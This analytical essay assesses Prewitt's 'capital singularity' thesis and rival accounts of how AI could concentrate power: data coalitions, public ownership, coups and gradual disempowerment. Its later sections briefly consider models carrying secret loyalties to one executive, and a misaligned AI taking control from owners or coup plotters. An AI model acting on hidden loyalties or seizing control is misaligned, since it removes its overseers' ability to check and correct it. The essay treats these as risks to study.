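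Disagreement within the industry is another obstacle to control by capital, as the New York primary shows. Public First outspent Leading the Future there by almost two to one. A capital singularity would remove that obstacle, since a single dominant actor would have no comparably rich opponent.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A dispute between Anthropic and the American government suggests that the state can still overrule a wealthy AI company. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and that the government refused any restrictions. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk. On September 25, 2026, a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the designation. The majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own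 models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, a November note by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

The ruling is hard to reconcile with the idea that capital simply commands politicians, because the company lost despite having money, a leading model and good lawyers. The loss may not be final. The company has asked the full court to rehear the case, and in August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. But a government's ability to punish a developer for limiting military uses hardly suggests that power is becoming more dispersed. Prewitt anticipated this danger too, writing that a state that controlled extremely capable AI would itself become an unaccountable power.

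### Open models

Prewitt identifies three forces that have dispersed power after earlier breakthroughs. Some technologies, such as personal computers, became cheap and widespread. In other cases the state intervened, as it did against the owners of printing presses, or people organised, as industrial workers did in unions. He thinks none of these forces would be enough on its own against AI.

Open-weight models are the modern equivalent of the personal computer. Prewitt's main doubt in January 2025 was that frontier models might pull ahead of them as general training data ran short and developers found better ways to use computing power. So far this hasn't stopped businesses from choosing open models. Some American companies, for example, use Chinese ones, which are cheap and easy to customise. Open models' pressure on frontier developers' prices therefore depends partly on whether Chinese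 developers keep publishing their models and the US government keeps letting companies use them.

Open models, though, offer much less protection against the capital singularity than they first seem to. The scenario starts with everyone having access to capable AI, so giving the teacher a free model as good as the property fund's still wouldn't let her buy the fields. Vincent, Prewitt and Li similarly warn that profiting from open models may depend on access to capital. Open models therefore work against a monopoly of AI developers but might speed up concentration among investors.

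### State power and public ownership

Prewitt thinks a country without the leading AI models has every reason to seek a share of the benefits but may have little leverage, while a country that has them may struggle to stay accountable to its citizens. He also expects direct regulation to do little to rebalance power, because AI crosses borders. The Pentagon case suggests that he underestimated how much a government can do to a company on its own territory, but it supports his worry about accountability.

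RadicalxChange has since become more interested in public ownership. *AI's Grand Bargain* (Erichsen, Prewitt and Henderson, 2026) says public equity in AI is now "a serious conversation". Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time tax, paid in stock, that would put half the equity of large AI developers into a fund that pays every American a dividend. An unsigned RadicalxChange essay on the proposal explains why the public's shares should stay in a collective fund. When Russia gave its citizens shares in state companies in the 1990s, well-placed buyers acquired them cheaply within weeks, and an oligarchy emerged. But a large public fund could fall under the control of the people it is supposed to restrain, and citizens who receive dividends from AI might stop objecting to how companies or governments use it.

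The essay also considers "partial common ownership", in which a developer names a price for its most capable model, pays a regular fee based on that price, and must sell to anyone who offers that price. With a 5% annual fee, a lab that values its model at $10 billion pays $500 million a year. If it declares $4 billion instead, it pays $200 million, but a buyer could take the model for $4 billion. An open market seems poorly suited to preventing a capital singularity, since the richest buyer could take whatever it wanted. RadicalxChange suggests that the government could be the only permitted buyer, as it was when Taiwan used a similar system for land from 1954 to 1977. That would prevent the richest private buyer from taking models, but the government could still take any frontier model at its declared price.

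### Collectively held datasets

Prewitt puts most of his hope in datasets that AI companies can't scrape. He concedes that specialised data is unlikely to be critical to the best general models, but argues that it could make a cheaper model competitive with them in one field.

Prewitt's main example is a national hospital system that places all its records under a single intermediary. These records are more complete than any that developers have had before. The intermediary protects patients' privacy and uses the records to train an advanced but non-frontier model, for which an open-weight model would be a natural starting point. If the trained model predicts heart failure, for example, better than any frontier model, the country can sell the service abroad and spend the proceeds at home. The intermediary never has to sell the records, so a foreign AI company that wants them must accept its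 terms.

The advantage might not last. If five similar countries build similar datasets, an AI company needs a deal with only one of them, just as the company in the news example didn't need any particular outlet. Foreign developers could also train their own models on the hospital model's answers, as some AI labs already do with their rivals' output. The country also still needs money for computing power, clinical trials and sales, so it would itself have to become a fairly large pool of capital.

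British choirs provide a small working precedent. Serpentine Arts Technologies, the artists Holly Herndon and Mat Dryhurst, and several partners created a legal and governance framework for a dataset of choral recordings that developers can use to train AI, according to RadicalxChange, one of the partners. The framework is useful progress because Prewitt considers the lack of legal templates an insurmountable obstacle to building intermediaries from the ground up. However, it is a poor test of leverage, because an AI company can manage without choral music far more easily than developers of a hospital model can manage without patients.

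The larger question is whether AI companies need new data badly enough to bargain for it. In November 2024, Prewitt and Henderson cited unnamed "expert forecasts" that AI systems might run out of scrapable data before 2026. They probably meant a 2022 estimate by the research group Epoch, which had revised it to between 2026 and 2032 some months before they wrote. They also expected synthetic data, generated by AI systems, to be of limited use. They thought that if both predictions held, data coalitions could anchor labour's power.

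Part of this has happened. By late 2025, Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, who work at a data company, were describing AI labs that were exhausting public data and turning to private sources. Yet data scarcity has not held back the most advanced models. Developers have also improved their algorithms, which can get more capability out of the same data and computing power. If these improvements continue, a coalition that withholds its data may slow developers less than Prewitt and Henderson hoped. The evidence isn't conclusive, because estimates of algorithmic progress often include gains from choosing or generating better training data.

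Even when data sells for a high price, the people it came from may receive little of the money. Jia, Oala and colleagues (2026) examined 73 public data deals and found that most of the value went to aggregators, while documented royalties for creators rounded to zero. This supports Prewitt's argument that an intermediary must have a legal duty to its members, because assembling a valuable dataset wouldn't guarantee them a share of the money.

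Prewitt's answer to scarcity is to produce data not yet collected, such as signals from brain implants, minute-by-minute blood chemistry, or continuous video of people's movements. He and Henderson suggest that unions could start sooner, by shielding the data that warehouse wearables and keystroke trackers generate until employers negotiate over its use. Shielding data that employers already want to collect seems a fairly safe way to gain leverage. Creating far more intimate records is riskier, because members would depend on the intermediary's rules long after handing over the data, and a hostile government or new owner could change those rules.

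## How the argument differs from misalignment and from other accounts of concentrated power

A company could use AI to gain economic power even if the AI were not misaligned. Suppose a company's AI does exactly what the company wants, answers truthfully, has no aims of its own and stops when told to. The company also holds most of the country's economically useful information, such as shop sales, freight schedules and planning archives, and owns most of the high streets. One of its tenants is a bakery that makes $60,000 a year before rent. From the baker's sales data and the records of thousands of similar shops that closed, the company knows she would close the shop if she kept less than $35,000, so it sets her rent at $25,000.

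An ordinary landlord would have had to guess, and might have charged $15,000 for fear of leaving the shop empty. The company could do the same to every tenant, supplier and borrower, and could spend some of the proceeds on politics. On Prewitt's account, the danger therefore remains, and a more capable AI would make it worse. The example assumes that the baker has no other landlord to turn to. If a rival had the same information and a shop next door, the two would bid the rent down.

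Some researchers use "alignment" more broadly, to mean that an AI serves humanity's interests, and in that sense the company's system is misaligned. Prewitt's distinction depends on the narrower meaning. Prewitt and Henderson drew this distinction in November 2024, when they wrote that the EU's AI Act is "focused on safety issues" and does not directly address "concentration and distortion of power". That criticism is a little unfair, because the EU deals with market power mainly through other laws. But European competition authorities rarely challenge a price just for being high, so those laws might not help the baker much either.

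In his January 2025 essay, Prewitt calls the safety of open models an important worry that others have documented well, and separately asks whether open models can stop power from concentrating. The distinction is useful because reducing one danger can worsen the other. Publishing a model's parameters disperses power, but the developer can't withdraw the model if it proves dangerous. Licensing a few trusted developers would make misuse easier to police, but would also protect them from competition. Prewitt wants open models to stay close to the frontier "within the bounds of safety", but doesn't say who should set those bounds.

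### Whether careless companies win

Vincent, Prewitt and Li blur this distinction in their preprint by calling the capital singularity a safety issue. They argue that any actor that came to dominate the economy would have had to set aside safety and social accountability to get there. They describe this as adverse selection, a process that favours the worst candidates. They add that if nobody can stop or slow AI in general, changing which actors it makes powerful may be the best available way to reduce catastrophic risk.

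An obvious objection is that carelessness is a bad investment. Suppose ten careful companies and ten careless ones each start with a value of 100. The careful ones spend money on testing and grow at 8% a year. The careless ones grow at 12%, but each has a 5% chance every year of an accident that bankrupts it. After 20 years, a careful company is worth about 466. A careless one is worth about 965 if it survives, but only 36% survive, so the average is about 346.

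Yet if the accidents are independent, there is a 99% chance that at least one careless company survives, and it will be twice the size of any careful one. A process that picks the largest company can therefore pick a careless one even when carelessness loses money on average. This invented example supports a weaker version of the selection claim. It also suggests that rare, ruinous penalties aren't enough, because the careless companies in it already risk bankruptcy. Inspections that lowered each careless company's annual growth by five percentage points, to 7%, would work better, since a surviving company would then reach only 387.

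The preprint's version is harder to defend, because it implies that a careful company could never come to dominate. That would be false if customers were willing to pay for safety. Vincent, Prewitt and Li themselves tell large technology companies that bargaining with information producers would make their services "safer and more reliable" and protect their market share, which would mean that some kinds of caution recover their costs.

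Reputation works best against failures that customers can see. A hospital will drop a model that keeps misreading scans, but it can't easily tell whether the developer skimped on tests for rare disasters. Powerful customers may also punish caution, as the Pentagon did when Anthropic insisted on limits to military use.

Regulation could change the result, but according to the preprint it probably would not do enough, partly because AI companies have political influence and rules adapt slowly. The companies could also use that influence to block collective bargaining, which needs an antitrust exemption and perhaps compulsory arbitration. A simple exemption, though, requires less of a government than yearly inspections would.

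Vincent, Prewitt and Li also give a more modest reason to think concentration harms safety. A test reveals little about an AI model that was trained on the questions. A hospital that has kept 10,000 patient records private can check whether a diagnostic model works on patients who weren't in its training data. If the developer buys the hospital, and every other holder of such records, no outsider can run that check. Regulators could write new questions to test a general chatbot, but they would need real cases to test a medical model.

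In the preprint, the dominant actor could be "human or AI". A misaligned AI might take control against its owners' wishes, but owners might also hand over control because the AI earns more than they do. Prewitt and Henderson reject the idea that AI itself should hold title to capital, which they call a "total surrender to automated power". But an AI could control capital without holding title to it. If the owners could no longer judge or reverse its decisions, it isn't clear that they would still have power, even though they would still be rich.

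### Other explanations of how power could concentrate

Several other writers describe how AI could concentrate power without being misaligned. In *The Means of Prediction and the Production Function of AI*, Kasy (2026) argues that whoever controls AI's inputs decides what it is for. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect decisions to move from local managers to headquarters. *AI-enabled coups*, a 2025 report by the research organisation Forethought, considers how a small group could use AI to seize a state. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, warn that people may lose influence over the economy, culture and government as AI replaces their labour and thought.

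| Account | Who gains power | Scarce input | Is misalignment necessary? | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prewitt | Owners of the largest pools of capital | Capital, once anyone can analyse information cheaply | No | Collective bargaining for information |
| Kasy | Whoever controls AI's inputs | Data, computing power, expertise and energy | No | Democratic control of AI's objectives |
| Brynjolfsson and Hitzig | The headquarters of large organisations | Local knowledge, until AI records it | No | Competition law, data rules and human oversight |
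| *AI-enabled coups* | A small group, perhaps inside a government or AI company | Control of the most capable AI | No | Models that refuse to help, audits and shared access |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Possibly AI systems and no person at all | Useful work, which AI does more cheaply than people | No | Monitoring and protecting human influence |

### Companies that control the inputs

The baker's landlord is close to a typical case for Kasy, an economist at Oxford. He defines AI as systems that maximise a measurable objective, and he thinks most controversial systems do this successfully. For example, a social media feed that promotes angry posts keeps people scrolling, as its owner intended. He therefore sees the key conflicts as between people rather than between people and machines. Prewitt treats misalignment as a separate problem that also matters, which seems more sensible because a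 company can choose a harmful objective and also lose control of its system.

Kasy's argument against individual data rights goes further than the genetic test. Suppose an insurer studies the health records of 50,000 volunteers using differential privacy, a method that adds enough randomness to hide whether any one person took part. The volunteers risk almost nothing by joining, but the insurer still learns which publicly available facts predict kidney disease and can refuse to cover everyone who fits the pattern.

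This supports Prewitt's premise that data is collective, but it is a problem for his remedy. If a coalition refused on behalf of five million members, the insurer would still learn the pattern from the 50,000 volunteers. The best reason to prefer Kasy's account is that democratic control over how insurers use predictions would protect people whether or not they belonged to a coalition.

Data is also only one of the four inputs on his list. Kasy cites a formula that researchers at Google DeepMind fitted to language models. In it, the part of a model's error that comes from limited data is inversely proportional to the amount of data raised to the power 0.28. A coalition that withheld a tenth of the training text would therefore increase that part of the error by only about 3%. The formula treats all text as interchangeable, so it understates the leverage of people who hold unique data, which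 is the kind Prewitt wants intermediaries to collect.

Prewitt could reply that democratic control needs leverage too. Kasy proposes sortition, in which randomly chosen people deliberate and decide, as juries do, and liquid democracy, in which people vote on issues themselves or delegate their votes. But an AI company needs a reason to obey a citizens' panel. Kasy accepts in his 2025 book, *The Means of Prediction*, that reformers need leverage over the profits of whoever controls AI's inputs. A data coalition could supply some of that leverage, and could negotiate limits on use as well as payment. Sortition could also help a coalition, because choosing some members by lot to set its terms would make it depend less on voter turnout, which was too low to sustain Facebook's experiment.

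The book also compares AI training to enclosure, in which English landowners fenced off fields that villagers had shared. The comparison isn't exact, because an article is still online after a company has trained on it. But free access to the article doesn't mean everyone gains equally from it.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig explain how a company could come to know so much. In their model, a headquarters and its local managers, who might run the cafés in a chain, divide the profits according to the Shapley value. A manager who owns her café has something to fall back on if negotiations fail, so she gets a larger share and has more reason to put effort into the café. As long as only she knows what the neighbourhood likes, it is efficient for her to own the café, because headquarters can't run it properly without her. Once AI has recorded what she knows, headquarters can own the cafés and coordinate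 them.

For a chain of *N* similar cafés, central ownership is certain to create more total value if

λ > (*N*/*K*) × [1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)].

*K* is the number of cafés whose information headquarters can process, and λ is the factor by which central coordination multiplies the payoff from a manager's extra effort. α is the share of the uncoordinated payoff that the manager could achieve without headquarters. Suppose there are 100 cafés and α is 0.2. If headquarters can process information from only 50 of them, λ must exceed about 2.4, so coordination must more than double the payoff from effort. If AI lets headquarters process information from all 100, coordination needs to raise that payoff by only a little over 20%. "Efficient" refers only to the total, so the manager may be worse off.

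Some evidence fits the model. In the 1980s, software at the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies told each shop when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also cite figures showing that retailers with fewer than 100 employees took more than half of American retail spending in 1982 but only about a quarter by 2017. These changes began long before language models, and information technology is only one possible cause.

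This account has an advantage because Brynjolfsson and Hitzig say when centralisation should stop. They expect local control to last longer where knowledge is hard to record, where unusual cases matter, or where the law requires a human to decide. They also suggest testing whether companies that adopt AI take decisions away from local managers. The capital singularity has no natural limit, and its supporters haven't proposed a comparable test.

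Prewitt could reply that the model concerns control within an organisation. A highly centralised café chain could still belong to millions of pension savers, so the model doesn't explain why separate fortunes would merge. The model also supports his and Henderson's suggestion that unions shield workplace data, since the café manager had bargaining power only while headquarters couldn't copy what she knew. The union would have to act early, though, because it can't take back knowledge that headquarters already has.

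### Rulers who no longer need people

The landlord and the café chain can gain power without breaking any law, whereas *AI-enabled coups* is about people who would take it illegitimately. Anyone who wanted to seize a country has always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who could block the attempt if enough of them refused. AI that could do their work would remove this check, and the more obedient it was, the greater the danger would be. Forethought therefore wants developers to build models that refuse to help anyone, including the developers' own executives, seize power. It also recommends outside audits and shared access to the most capable systems.

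The audits would look partly for secret loyalties, meaning hidden instructions to serve a particular person. These are hard to classify because a model that secretly served one executive would be doing what he intended but not what anyone else at the company intended.

A coup doesn't require great wealth, and a head of government might attempt one with no capital of his own. The AI industry's poor results in the 2026 midterms suggest that money is an unreliable way to control politics, so coups may deserve more attention than Prewitt gives them. Developers could also adopt many of Forethought's safeguards now, while data coalitions still need new laws. But the safeguards wouldn't help the baker, because charging her a high rent is legal. Prewitt could add that a sufficiently rich company might persuade a government to weaken the safeguards later.

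A commenter in the forum discussion of *AI-enabled coups* gives another reason to think that concentration and misalignment are connected. People attempting a coup would have to trust their AI, because most humans would oppose them and so couldn't help supervise it. If the AI were misaligned, it would be well placed to take power for itself. Something similar could happen to the owner of a vast fortune who had replaced every employee likely to object. This argument connects the two dangers more securely than the selection claim does, because it doesn't assume that careless companies win.

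Kulveit and colleagues go further and argue that even the owners may lose control. Suppose the landlord's shareholders ask the AI to maximise profit, and it does. Managers who overrule it make less profit, and investors replace them. After some years, nobody at the company understands the AI's decisions well enough to question them, although it has never disobeyed an instruction. The same could happen in a government that relied on AI for advice and administration.

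All this could happen in an economy of 10,000 competing companies, without a capital singularity. That is a strong reason to prefer *Gradual Disempowerment*, since dispersing capital wouldn't solve the problem it describes. Kulveit and colleagues also point out that redistribution through the state shifts the burden onto the state. If a public fund paid everyone a dividend from AI profits, people would depend on the government, while the government would depend less on their work and taxes. People would then need another way to keep the government responsive.

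Prewitt would answer that AI companies may still want fresh data from people whose labour they no longer need, and that an intermediary could withhold that data. This is weaker leverage than a strike, because the companies can keep using the data they already have.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, for assuming that technology keeps advancing without interruption while people lose influence. This criticism applies less to the capital singularity. If unpaid producers publish less, as Vincent, Prewitt and Li expect, AI models might improve more slowly or get worse, so concentration might slow the progress that drives it. But the dominant companies would already own the fields and the shops, and they wouldn't have to give them up if the models got worse.
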